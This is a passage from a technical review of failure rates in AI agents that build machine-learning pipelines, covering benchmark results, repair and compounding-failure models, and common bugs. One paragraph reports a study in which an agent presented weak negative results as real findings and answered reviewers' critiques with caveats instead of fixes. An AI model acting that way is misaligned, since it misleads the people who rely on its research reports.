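| CWM | 12.3% | 73.5% | 91.0% | 0.041 | 0.287 | 0.302 |
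| Devstral | 5.8% | 50.0% | – | 0.018 | 0.179 | – |

Averaged over the six models, a single draft produced a valid result 25% of the time, and tree search did so 75% of the time. This is the clearest evidence of how much repeated attempts within a run reduce failures. The mean rate of valid results over all 14 agents is 55.1%, although one figure caption in the paper gives 59.3%.

Dividing each score by the valid rate gives a rough estimate of the average quality of valid results. For gpt-oss-120b, this is about 0.50 with either one draft or tree search. With tree search, it rises only from 0.45 to 0.48 for gpt-oss-20b, and by 0.05 to 0.09 for GPT-4o, CWM and Devstral. Only o3-mini improves a lot, from 0.27 to 0.46. So for most of these models, tree search raised the overall score mainly by turning failures into valid results. It may also have improved solutions to individual tasks by more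 than these averages show, because a single draft is more likely to work on easy tasks, which probably raises the average of its few valid results.

The agent that failed least often did not have the highest score. CWM with ReAct failed in 9% of runs and scored 0.302, whereas gpt-oss-120b with tree search failed in 20% and scored 0.402. Lupidi and colleagues suggest that agents that take risks may perform better. The evidence is weak, since those two agents use different models. With CWM, the more reliable scaffold scored slightly higher. GPT-4o was about equally reliable with ReAct and tree search, but scored much better with tree search.

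Agents beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks in at least one run. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, an agent trained two language models and combined their outputs with a third, simpler model. The combined system reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the published method.

Later agents did better. The agent in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which runs experiments on several GPUs at once, beat the published result on six tasks. *AI Research Preference Models* reports a score of 0.684 for AIRA-dojo with a newer language model, Qwen3.6-27B, under the same limit of 24 hours on one GPU. Fewer failures alone could not have produced this improvement, because even an agent that never failed would have scored only 0.50 if quality given success had stayed at 0.50. The comparison is approximate, partly because the zero point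 depends on the worst run observed.

Tests that supply more code measure failure differently. In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the agent improved on the supplied baseline in only 1 of 15 evaluations, though in one run it beat a published solution. The other 14 evaluations can include both crashes and working methods that scored too low, so 1 in 15 is not the rate at which the agent produced valid results. With so few evaluations, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 32%.

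1GC-7RC gives the agent a working baseline, so a low failure rate there would be weak evidence that the same agent could build the pipeline from an empty folder.

### How repair raises the chance of a valid result

A simple model shows how much debugging could help. Let p0 be the chance that the first program works, r the chance that any one repair fixes a broken program, and d the number of repairs allowed. The run fails only if the first program and every repair fail, so

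chance of a working program = 1 − (1 − p0)(1 − r)^d

With p0 = 0.4 and r = 0.3, one repair raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.58. After two repairs it is 0.71, and after five it is

1 − 0.6 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.90

An agent that gets its first program right less than half the time could therefore finish nine out of ten runs, even though most individual repairs fail.

The model is too optimistic, however, because it treats every repair as an independent try with the same chance of success. In the eight-hour runs by Ko and colleagues, plain AIDE produced about 145 programs per run, yet 22% of its runs ended without a valid result. If each program had an independent 16% chance of working, all of them would fail in only about one run in a hundred billion. Independent tries would produce the 22% failure rate only if about 1% of programs worked.

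One reason is that bugs differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the broken programs have an easy bug that each repair fixes with probability 0.6, and the other half have a bug the agent can never fix. The average r is still 0.3 at the first repair. But after five repairs the chance of a working program is only

1 − 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.4⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 0.70

and further repairs add almost nothing. The easy bugs disappear early, which leaves the agent spending its remaining attempts on the impossible ones.

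Success rates also vary between tasks. Ko and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of programs that AIDE had written with five different language models. On the 17 competitions they kept, 38.6% of the programs finished cleanly and wrote a submission. On four image competitions they left out, between 2.3% and 11.6% did. An average over all the tasks would exaggerate how much repairs help on the hard ones.

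A successful repair can also expose another bug. A program that crashes while loading the data never reaches the training code, so the agent learns about a fault in training only after fixing the loading. Ko and colleagues provide indirect evidence with a baseline that predicts a program's result by copying the recorded result of the program it came from. For 578 repair attempts, the copied exception type was correct about 20% of the time, and the copied output matched about 9% of the time. Since they also note that most repair attempts are still buggy, failed repairs seem to replace one error with a different one more often than they repeat it. However, the sample excluded near-copies of other programs, so it probably understates how often an agent gets stuck on the same error.

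The language model that writes the repair is usually the one that wrote the bug, so if it misunderstood the file format the first time, it may do so again. Some scaffolds make this worse by restricting how the model can investigate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that a fixed debugging prompt, which lets the model rewrite the program once and then run it, is inadequate for complex errors. Their agent can inspect the data, run small tests and try several fixes before it returns a program. AIRA-dojo keeps the single rewrite but shows the model the earlier repairs.

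Time also limits how many repairs an agent can try. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent working on one GPU can evaluate only about 1 to 20 programs a day on tasks that need heavy computation. A program that crashes in its first second wastes almost no time, but one that trains for four hours and then crashes while writing its predictions uses up a sixth of the day.

### Searching over programs

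When a repair fails, the agent must choose between repairing again and starting over. In the example above, the probability that at least one of six independent first drafts works is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 0.95, compared with 0.90 for one draft and five repairs. Starting over is better here because a new draft is more likely to work than a repair. Repair is better when the program is long and has one small fault. Neither repairs nor new drafts are reliably independent of earlier attempts, since a model may make the same mistake in every new draft.

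Tree search combines debugging and retries. AIDE starts with a few drafts and repairs each broken program only up to a fixed depth, so one bug it can't fix doesn't use up the whole run. It then submits the program with the best validation score. *MLEvolve* (2026) uses three initial drafts and extends three branches at once, for up to 500 steps or 12 hours. AIRA-dojo also shows the model other programs from the same parent, to encourage it to write something different.

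Pro² Agent discourages repetition with a formula. Before running an experiment, it lists ideas for solving each problem it has identified, and gives each idea a confidence b between 0 and 1. If it has already made N attempts at a problem, the priority of an idea for that problem is

b / (N + 1)

An idea with a confidence of 0.8 has a priority of only 0.2 after three attempts at the same problem, so the agent would first try an idea with a confidence of 0.3 for a problem it hasn't attempted. When an experiment crashes or gains too little, the agent restores the earlier code and lowers its confidence in the idea.

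It's unclear how much a more elaborate search rule helps. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite an earlier AIRA-dojo study in which advanced search methods did not significantly beat the greedy rule when the prompts were fixed, although noisy evaluation may have hidden a difference. A better starting point can matter more. On MLE-bench Lite, Chen and colleagues compared Pro² Agent with a plain coding loop that used the same language models and tools. The plain loop gained more from search but never matched Pro² Agent's first program. The plain loop's first complete program won a medal on 12% of tasks, and the best of its first five valid programs did so on 30%. For Pro² Agent, the figures were 58% and 67%.

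Agents can also save time by judging programs before running them. In *AI Research Preference Models*, AIRA-dojo writes 15 candidate programs at each step, a language model compares them in a knockout tournament, and only the winner runs. This raised the AIRS-Bench score from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the judge could first run five-minute experiments. The agents reached the original score after about 15 hours instead of 24. A system that ran all 15 candidates and kept the one with the best validation score reached 0.748, but this comparison ignored the extra running time.

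The small model that Ko and colleagues trained to predict a program's output serves a similar purpose. In their 12-hour runs, the five agents that used its predictions produced a valid file 90.2% to 100% of the time, compared with 84.3% for plain AIDE. This is direct evidence that training can lower the failure rate, but the predictor had an unusual advantage because it had learned from almost 500,000 earlier programs for the same 17 competitions. On three competitions outside its training data, it predicted program output correctly 53% of the time, compared with 78% on familiar ones. Ko and colleagues didn't test whether its predictions would still raise the valid-file rate on unfamiliar tasks.

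Another approach is to train the agent's language model. *MLExpert* (2026) fine-tunes a model on recorded attempts by a teacher model, after removing tasks that overlap with the test. Its main measure is the medal rate, which can rise because agents fail less or because they predict better. In one of its comparisons, changing only the scaffold also changed the medal rate. Nex-N2.5-mini, an existing model, won medals on 47.0% of MLE-bench Lite tasks in MLExpert's scaffold and 36.4% in Claude Code, a general-purpose coding scaffold.

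### What pass@k conceals

Repairs happen within a run, but a user can also repeat the whole run. Researchers often measure the benefit with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. To estimate it for one task, they make n runs, count the c successes and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures. They then average the result over the tasks.

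An agent that succeeds in 2 of 16 runs has a pass@1 of 12.5% but a pass@8 of 77%. The pass@8 figure is accurate, and it is useful to someone who can run the agent eight times and recognise a successful run. But it doesn't show that the agent fails in seven of every eight runs.

An average pass@k also doesn't show which tasks benefit from retries. In the study by Chan and colleagues, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of single runs, and its pass@8 was 34.1%. If its chance had been 16.9% in every competition, pass@8 would have been about 77%. Its successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of competitions, and it still won no medal in most of the others after eight tries.

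Repeating the run made almost no difference for one recent agent. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a medal in at least one of three runs for 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%. Chen and colleagues list its average single-run medal rate as 70.2%. If both figures describe the same runs, the agent won a medal in about 158 of its 162 runs on those 54 competitions and in none of its runs on the other 21. Its remaining failures therefore seem consistent rather than random, and a fourth run would probably not fix them.

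A high pass@k also helps little if the user can't tell which run succeeded. Agents face the same problem within a run when they choose which program to submit. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite experiments in which choosing the final program by its hidden test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, which means the agents had already written better programs than the ones they submitted.

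Results from a long development effort are harder still to interpret. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) gives the share of MLE-bench Lite tasks on which its best recorded result earned a medal, and rightly warns that this is not a pass@1 estimate. The developers used the grades they saw between versions to guide their work, and some confirmation runs replayed an existing prediction file instead of repeating the search. Such a figure shows what people and agents can achieve together on familiar tasks, but it can't be used to predict how often the finished agent would succeed on its own.

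Researchers can also exclude doubtful results, though this may lower their scores. On nine MLE-bench competitions, *Praxist* (2026) discarded the whole chain of programs that led to the previous best attempt and substituted a clean submission, which lowered the medal on four of them. It also counts competitions without a final score as having no medal, so its average includes those failures.

### Recent agents that finish but fall short

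Agents in 2026 still sometimes finish a run with nothing to grade. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can control how long they work, records 56 such runs across its benchmarks. In each, the agent either never saved an answer, submission or trained model, or lost it when the run ended. Six of the 56 runs were on PostTrainBench, where the task is to improve a small language model through further training.

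On difficult research tasks, agents more often produce a working result that isn't good enough. *NatureBench* (2026) asks agents to match results published in *Nature* and its sister journals. Even GLM-5.1, one of the weaker agents at producing output, obtained a score on 93.3% of the tasks. Most of the agents' results were moderately worse than the published ones, and only a minority matched them.

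Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents an even less defined job. They asked an agent to write a paper answering the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model fees, additional credit for GPUs and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

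The agent completed all the engineering for both papers without human help, and the code ran, but reviewers clearly rejected them, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had tested its ideas on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. It dropped its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. When automated reviewers pointed out design flaws, it mostly added caveats to the text instead of designing better experiments.

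Time management was again a problem. In 2024, many MLE-bench agents started programs too demanding for their machines, while the agent in this study finished with hours to spare and used less than half of its budget for model fees, even though the instructions encouraged it to spend the rest.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and saw nearly all the same weaknesses, which makes it less likely that the first scaffold caused them. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but bias is unlikely to explain such low scores entirely. The study is better evidence about the quality of the research than about reliability, since it covers only three runs.

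Both papers also broke the conference's technical requirements because the agent did not follow explicit instructions, including a strict length limit. A submission system that enforced the rules could have rejected the papers before anyone read them.

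## Why more parts to write means more failures

An agent that starts from an empty folder has to get every stage of the pipeline right. Suppose the pipeline has m parts and the agent gets each one right with probability r. If the pipeline works only when every part does, and the parts fail independently, then

chance that the whole pipeline works = r^m

A six-part pipeline works 74% of the time when r, the chance that each part works, is 0.95, but only 53% of the time when r is 0.90. Halving the chance of a faulty part from 10% to 5% therefore cuts the pipeline's failure rate from 47% to 26%.

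In this model, r is the chance that a part works at the end of the run, after any repairs. The formula can also be used to calculate r from the success rate of the whole pipeline. Pro² Agent produced 75 valid files in a row, which implies a success rate of at least 96.1%. If its pipelines have seven stages that fail independently, each stage must work at least 99.4% of the time.

### Joins between parts and shared causes of failure

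The formula leaves out the joins between parts, where two correct parts can still be incompatible because they use different data shapes or units. A chain of m parts has m − 1 joins. If each join works with probability a, the chance of a working pipeline becomes r^m · a^(m−1). With r and a both at 0.95, a six-part pipeline works 57% of the time, compared with 74% if the joins never failed.

The formula also assumes that faults are independent, but some problems, such as misreading the task or running out of time, can ruin a run however many parts it has. Suppose 80% of runs avoid such problems, and each part then works 90% of the time. One-part tasks would succeed 72% of the time and six-part tasks 0.8 × 0.9⁶, or about 43%. Estimating the six-part rate by raising 72% to the sixth power would give only 14%.

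The formula r^m overestimates the chance of success when parts work individually but don't fit together, and underestimates it when failures share a cause, so the size of the real effect has to be measured in experiments.

### One module or all of them

DiscoBench allows a direct comparison because its tasks leave either one module or all of them blank. Goldie and colleagues presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. It covers 14 areas of machine learning, including image classification, language modelling, greenhouse gas forecasting and the detection of speech in brain recordings. Each area has between one and seven modules. There are 60 tasks with one blank module, plus one task per area with every module blank. These tasks are a small selection from the roughly 99 billion that the DiscoGen generator can produce by varying the modules, datasets and other settings.

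The agent works step by step in the ReAct style, with up to 24 hours per run. It can take up to 80 actions when one module is blank and up to 100 when all are. In image classification, the agent can test its code on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, and the grader uses five hidden ones, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. After the run, DiscoGen rebuilds the codebase for the hidden datasets and, of the agent's work, keeps only the modules it had to write, so a module that relies on the agent's edits to another file will break.

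Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight language models, with three runs per task. The table shows how often each model produced a valid solution. I calculated the last column from r^m, which I explain below.

| Language model | One module, single run | All modules, single run | One module, at least one of three runs | All modules, at least one of three runs | All modules, predicted by r^m |
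|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 59.5% | 17.8% | 82.1% | 26.5% | 16% |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 79.7% | 46.2% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 89.0% | 63.1% | 28% |

All three models failed more often when they had to write every module. Success rates fell most for gpt-oss-120b, by 42 percentage points, and least for Devstral 2, by 16. Every task had a valid solution from at least one model, so none was impossible.

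### Testing the formula

I predicted each model's success rate in each domain by raising its one-module success rate, r, to the power of the number of modules, then averaged the results over the 14 domains. The domains have 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 modules. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the predicted success rate falls from 71% with one module to 9% with seven, and averages 28% across the domains.

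The prediction is close for gpt-oss-120b, 13 points too low for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about a third of the true figure for Devstral 2. Model unlearning, which removes specific knowledge from a language model, has only one module, so blanking all of its modules is the same as blanking one. Leaving out model unlearning lowers the predictions to 12%, 10% and 24%. The paper's appendix lists fewer modules for two of the domains, but using those counts raises the predictions by at most about one point.

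Faults within a run may share causes, but differences between domains can also make the success rate on whole tasks higher than the pooled per-module rate would suggest. Suppose an agent always succeeds in one three-module domain, and in another gets each module right only 20% of the time. Its pooled success rate per module is 60%, so the expected success rate on tasks with all three modules blank would be 0.6³, or 22%. The true average is about 50%, even though faults within each domain are independent.

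Devstral 2 solved 46.2% of the all-module tasks at least once in three tries, only slightly more than its single-run rate of 39.3%. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that it succeeded in about 85% of its runs on the tasks it could solve at all. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 78% of them in three tries. Devstral 2 seems to have handled some domains reliably and failed completely in others, and a pooled r can't represent that difference.

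The test has other weaknesses. Agents had 25% more actions when all the modules were blank, which helps them beat the prediction. Each model also had only about 40 all-module runs, in groups of three on the same task, so the observed rates are imprecise. In earlier results on the *DiscoGen* project website, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell from 80.0% with one module to 25.7% with all of them, a much steeper fall than in the conference paper. I wouldn't rely much on the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2, but the gap for Devstral 2 is probably too large to be chance.

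### Adding modules within one domain

Goldie and colleagues varied the number of blank modules within a single domain, so that differences between domains could not affect the results. They used on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from its own most recent attempts, for example at playing a simple video game. The domain has six modules, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations with at least one blank. They tested all three models on every combination, and success rates fell consistently as the number of blank modules rose.

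The *DiscoGen* website gives figures for an earlier version of this sweep, which used four modules and therefore had 15 combinations. The r^m predictions are in brackets.

| Language model | 1 module | 2 modules | 3 modules | 4 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0% | 47.2% (56%) | 8.3% (42%) | 0.0% (32%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.0% | 11.1% (25%) | 8.3% (13%) | 0.0% (6%) |
| Devstral 2 | 29.2% | 27.8% (9%) | 0.0% (2%) | 0.0% (1%) |

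Here the formula overestimates success for DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the reverse of the result across domains. Mismatches between modules could explain this, but so could one especially hard module. An agent that always got three of the four modules right and never the fourth would succeed on 75% of one-module tasks, 50% of two-module tasks (three of the six pairs avoid the hard module), 25% of three-module tasks and none of the four-module tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rates with one and two modules are very close to these, but its 8.3% with three modules is lower than a single hard module would explain.

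The training loop is a likely candidate for the hard module. When Goldie and colleagues repeated one-module tasks until each model had three successes, they had to leave out the training loop in this domain because successes were too rare. The training loop also has the most connections to other modules, since it has to call the network, the loss and the optimiser correctly. The four-module column covers only one combination, so its zeros are weak evidence of exactly how low the true rates are.

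In a similar experiment on research code, the success rate also fell more steeply than r^m predicts. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, took the code of four machine-learning papers and removed between one and five functions, which averaged about 26 lines. The agent received the paper without its numerical results, rewrote the functions and ran the experiments. It passed only if every result was within 5% of the original code's result.

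| Language model | 1 function removed | 2 functions removed | Predicted for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most of the models almost never passed. With two missing, all four did worse than predicted, but the tests also became harder in other ways. The average number of results to reproduce rose from 6.1 to 8.7, while the agent still had 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1 in model fees. The mix of tasks changed too, because a paper with many removable functions supplies far more pairs than a paper with few.

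Kim and colleagues also found a reason why each missing part makes the others harder to write. When only one function was missing, GPT-4o often did fairly well without access to the paper, apparently because the rest of the code showed what the function had to do. The paper mattered more as more functions were removed, because less code remained to show what the missing ones had to do.

### Starting with working code

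Goldie and colleagues tested whether a complete working version helps even more than surrounding code, using DeepSeek-V3.2 in eight domains where experiments run quickly. The model's runs ended in a valid solution 75.4% of the time when the modules started empty and 92.4% when they started with standard implementations. The agent could have submitted the standard implementations unchanged, so the 7.6% of runs that still failed show that an agent can also break a working pipeline.

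*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a coding tool and a language model on 20 general software projects, mostly in C++. It compared results on the 15 projects that supply part of the code with results on the five that supply none. Each project's score was the weighted share of tests it passed.

All 16 combinations scored lower on the tasks without starting code, by an average of 16 points out of 100, but the drop varied widely. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 fell from 79.2 to 69.2, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Pro fell from 74.6 to 35.5. Claude Code with GPT-5 fell only from 50.7 to 50.6, although its score with starting code was already the lowest of the three.

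The two groups contain different projects, so the lack of starting code may not be the only cause. The problems come from university programming courses, and students' submissions averaged about 48 points on the first group and 45 on the second, a much smaller gap than the agents' 16 points. This suggests that the from-scratch projects aren't much harder in general. But five projects is a small sample, and the agents' scores on them varied widely. With Claude Code, five models averaged final scores of 98 on a file-storage project and 18 on a system for managing programming contests.

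A project's size was also a poor guide to its difficulty. Students' solutions to that file-storage project averaged more than 3,000 lines, yet agents nearly always got it right. Across all 20 projects, the rank correlation between an agent's score and the number of files in the students' solutions was −0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few projects. The parts that matter in r^m are the ones an agent might plausibly get wrong, and counting files or lines doesn't identify them.

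Some of the failures that Lu and colleagues describe came from combining parts. In one project, agents left their own test code in the submission, including a second definition of main, the function where a C++ program starts. Each piece could compile alone, but the two definitions kept the combined program from compiling.

### Syntax errors and hardcoded shapes

In DiscoBench, Goldie and colleagues attribute most failures to syntax errors and to code that works only on the datasets the agent used. Their main example of such code is a hardcoded shape, where the program contains a fixed number that it should have read from the data.

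One of the successful modules shows how easily this happens. DiscoBench's reinforcement learning tasks include small video games on a grid, and the standard code passes each game state to the network as a flat list of numbers. An agent wrote a network that first rearranges a list of 400 numbers into a 10 by 10 grid with four values per square. It performed very well in all four games the benchmark used, and Goldie and colleagues single it out as one of two especially good results. But the grid's dimensions are fixed in the code, so the program would stop with an error if a new game supplied 700 numbers.

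If a module assumes that data has a particular shape, an agent can't discover the bug by running its code when every dataset it can access has that shape. The module fails only when the grader tests it on data of a different shape. Writing more modules creates more chances for this mistake, since the network, the preprocessing and the loss may all depend on the size of the data.

This cause of failure makes DiscoBench harder than most pipeline tasks. In a Kaggle competition, the test images normally have the same size and classes as the training images, so hardcoding the number of classes as 200 causes no error. DiscoBench's failure rates probably overstate how often the same models would fail to build a pipeline for one fixed dataset. They are more relevant to someone who wants to reuse the code on other data.

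Better instructions seem to prevent some failures. Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the prompt for the DeepSeek-V3.2 agent 30 times, based on the results of earlier versions. They did this with 1, 5, 10 or 30 different practice tasks, all from ten of the 14 domains, then tested the final prompts on DiscoBench.

| Practice tasks | Valid, ten practised domains | Valid, four other domains |
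|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 74.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 72.4% |
| 30 | 75.2% | 72.3% |

The prompt from a single task consists largely of score targets and settings for two games, Breakout and Freeway. The five-task prompt focuses more on fixing bugs, such as missing imports and mismatched dimensions. It also covers at length a units error, in which a program rescales the values it learns to predict but doesn't convert its predictions back. The 30-task prompt has more general advice, such as running the code immediately, making one change at a time and avoiding methods that fit the training data too closely.

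With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in 65.7% of its DiscoBench runs. Runs with the 30-task prompt succeeded more often in both groups of domains, even though they were limited to 50 or 60 actions instead of 80 or 100. The comparison doesn't include the standard prompt at the lower limit, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The improvement is also small next to the 31-point gap between the same model's success rates when it writes one module and when it writes all of them.

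### Valid modules that lose to the baseline

Even when the agents' modules worked, they were usually worse than the standard ones. To compare results across domains, Goldie and colleagues use Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Two models "play" each other on every dataset, and the one with the better result wins. For ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

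so a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time.

DiscoBench ratings normally include a penalty for failure. A model with more valid runs out of three always beats a model with fewer, however good the solutions are, so the ratings combine how often a model fails with the quality of its successful runs. The researchers don't apply the penalty in comparisons with the baseline, which is the original code with no modules blank.

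To separate failure rate from module quality, the researchers repeated the one-module tasks until each model had three valid runs, leaving out a few tasks where this would have cost too much. When failures were penalized, gpt-oss-120b had a slightly higher rating on the hidden datasets than Devstral 2, at 944 against 924. When only valid runs counted, Devstral 2 led by 954 to 894. Devstral 2 failed more often on one-module tasks but wrote better modules when it succeeded.

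| Only valid runs | Rating on the agent's datasets | Rating on hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | 1080 | 1153 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1049 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 986 | 954 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 885 | 894 |

No model beat the baseline overall, although some solutions did on individual tasks. The baseline would win about 54% of comparisons with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the datasets that the agents could use, and about 71% on the hidden datasets. The agents were apparently tuning their modules to the datasets they could use. This is a milder version of hardcoding a shape, because the code still runs on new data but performs worse against the baseline.

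These results are weak because the baselines are well-known methods that Goldie and colleagues didn't select as the best for each dataset. An agent that recognised its own method was worse could have written the standard one instead. If agents had done this reliably, they would have matched the baseline and avoided many of the failures.

### Stronger models

All three models in DiscoBench date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The r^m formula suggests that better models should improve most on tasks with the most modules. Raising r from 0.71 to 0.95 increases the success rate by about a third on a one-module task, but from 9% to 70% on a seven-module task. At r = 0.99, the seven-module task succeeds 93% of the time, so compounding causes few failures.

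Two newer benchmarks use stronger models, but neither is designed to measure how failures increase as more of the code goes missing. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) tests six agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on improving a language model and the software around it. Every agent gets the same base model and initial training data. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives an agent four hours on one GPU to improve the training method in an existing research repository. The agent may rewrite any or all of the data pipeline, loss, optimiser and training loop. If it rewrites several parts, it must make them work together, as agents must in DiscoBench, but it can also leave most of the code alone.

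## Bugs that leave a run with no result

Some fatal bugs stop a pipeline in its first second, while others appear only after hours of training. Python checks a program's syntax before running it, but looks for packages, functions and files only when it reaches the lines that use them. A misspelled function name in the last line causes no error until the model has finished training. Mistakes in the output file can appear even later, because a program can write an invalid file and exit normally.

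### What the studies asked agents to do

Much of the evidence about these bugs comes from five studies, only two of which had agents build pipelines. *SEMPIPES* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026) introduced a programming system for data preparation and compared it with complete programs that AIDE and a general coding agent called mini-SWE-agent wrote for seven tasks. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned 25 Kaggle notebooks into tasks in which a second language model plays a data analyst who gives instructions step by step. The agent writes the code and delivers a file of predictions.

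The other three studies set different tasks. *Deep-Bench* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had language models write 520 single functions from real deep-learning projects, without letting them run or repair the code. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had agents change existing machine-learning repositories, for instance to reject bad input data. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a paper, its code and a fresh cloud machine, and had them install everything that one of the paper's experiments needs. About half of its 51 tasks came from AI research.

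| Study | The agent's job | What the researchers sorted | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovcharenko and colleagues | Build a pipeline | Examples of failed pipelines | At least one of two agents failed on six of seven tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Build a pipeline from step-by-step instructions | Invalid submissions | Valid files in 12% to 100% of runs |
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | Write one function | Faults in functions that failed a test | 31% of functions for GPT-4o |
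| Tran and colleagues | Change a repository | Tasks with at least one failed test | 13% to 31% of tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | Install published code | Failed runs | 8% to 51% of tasks |

### Missing packages and broken imports

```python
import timm
model = timm.create_model("resnet18", num_classes=200)
```

If timm, a library of image models, isn't installed, the first line stops the program with `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'timm'`. The usual fix is to install timm or rewrite the code to use a package that is already installed. Installation can fail if the machine has no internet access, or it can put timm in a different copy of Python from the one that runs the program.

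Debugging during a run doesn't help if every new draft imports the same missing package. Ovcharenko and colleagues saw several cases in which all of AIDE's programs failed because it tried to use an uninstalled library. They had to update the installed packages or change the prompt to encourage other libraries, then restart AIDE. On a photo-labelling task, AIDE's program crashed because it used a library that they describe as non-existent. They estimate from experience, not measurement, that up to a quarter of AIDE's code would not run at first.

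Imports between a project's own files can also fail. When the agent runs a file in the `src` folder directly, that file can import a neighbouring file by its bare name. The same import fails when a test loads the file from the project's main folder, so a program that worked when the agent ran it may still fail the test.

Import and dependency problems were common in the repository changes that Tran and colleagues tested. The table gives the shares of failed tasks for their three coding agents, which could run commands and fix their work.

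| Diagnosis | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code does the wrong thing | 56.8% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| Failed or missing import | 20.5% | 20.0% | 34.7% |
| Missing dependency | 13.6% | 14.0% | 20.0% |
| Missing file | 4.5% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Syntax error | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unreadable settings or data | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Test ran out of time | 0.0% | 14.0% | 1.3% |
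| *Tasks completed* | *31.2%* | *19.4%* | *16.5%* |

Imports and dependencies together account for about a third of the failures in the first two columns and more than half in the third. Three simpler agents completed 13% to 17% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 16.9% in the simpler scaffold and 31.2% in Codex, so the scaffold probably matters here as well as the model.

A failed task was often close to working. Codex passed 68.7% of the tests, but a task counts as complete only if all of its roughly seven tests pass. If the failed tests had been spread at random, Codex would have completed only about 7% of the tasks. It completed more than that, so its failures were concentrated in some tasks. This is expected if a single broken import makes every test that loads the file fail.

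### Functions that the installed version lacks

```python
train = pd.read_csv("train.csv")
train = train.append(extra_rows)
```

Calls like `train.append(extra_rows)` were common for years, but pandas, the standard Python library for tables, removed `append` in version 2.0. The call now raises `AttributeError: 'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'append'`, and `pd.concat([train, extra_rows])` fixes it. Language models learn from code written for many versions of a library, so they can easily produce a call that worked in an older version but fails in the current one.

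Models also write calls that were never correct. GPT-4o called `torch.idct` to compute an inverse discrete cosine transform, but PyTorch has no function by that name. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest using SciPy's version instead. Of the 421 faults they labelled in GPT-4o's code, 46 were wrong attributes, including misused library functions, and 32 were references to objects that did not exist or that the code had not defined.

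An agent can also install an older version of the library, but that may clash with other packages. If no compatible version is available, the agent may have to write the missing functions itself. In one task, Wang and colleagues asked agents to install SILT, a 2011 data-storage system whose code relies on features since removed from a supporting library. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the simple cases, could not solve the rest and stopped. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that recreated the old features with current ones, edited eight other files and passed.

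### Wrong paths and file formats

```python
with open("data/train.json") as f:
    records = json.load(f)
```

If the data is in a different folder, the first line raises `FileNotFoundError`. If the path is right but the file holds one record per line, the second line raises `JSONDecodeError: Extra data`, because `json.load` accepts only a single JSON value. This layout is common for large datasets, and reading the file line by line solves the problem. An agent can avoid both errors by listing the folder and printing the start of each file before it writes loading code.

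In the tests by Ovcharenko and colleagues, AIDE crashed while processing a JSON file of online conversations. The researchers had also hoped to include tasks on measurements of individual cells in their benchmark, but both of their agents repeatedly failed to load the data.

### Mismatched shapes, types and devices

A tensor is PyTorch's name for an array of numbers. An operation on two tensors works only if their shapes are compatible, as in this simplified version of a mistake that GPT-4o made in Deep-Bench:

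```python
images = torch.rand(8, 3, 64, 64)
shift = torch.rand(8, 3)
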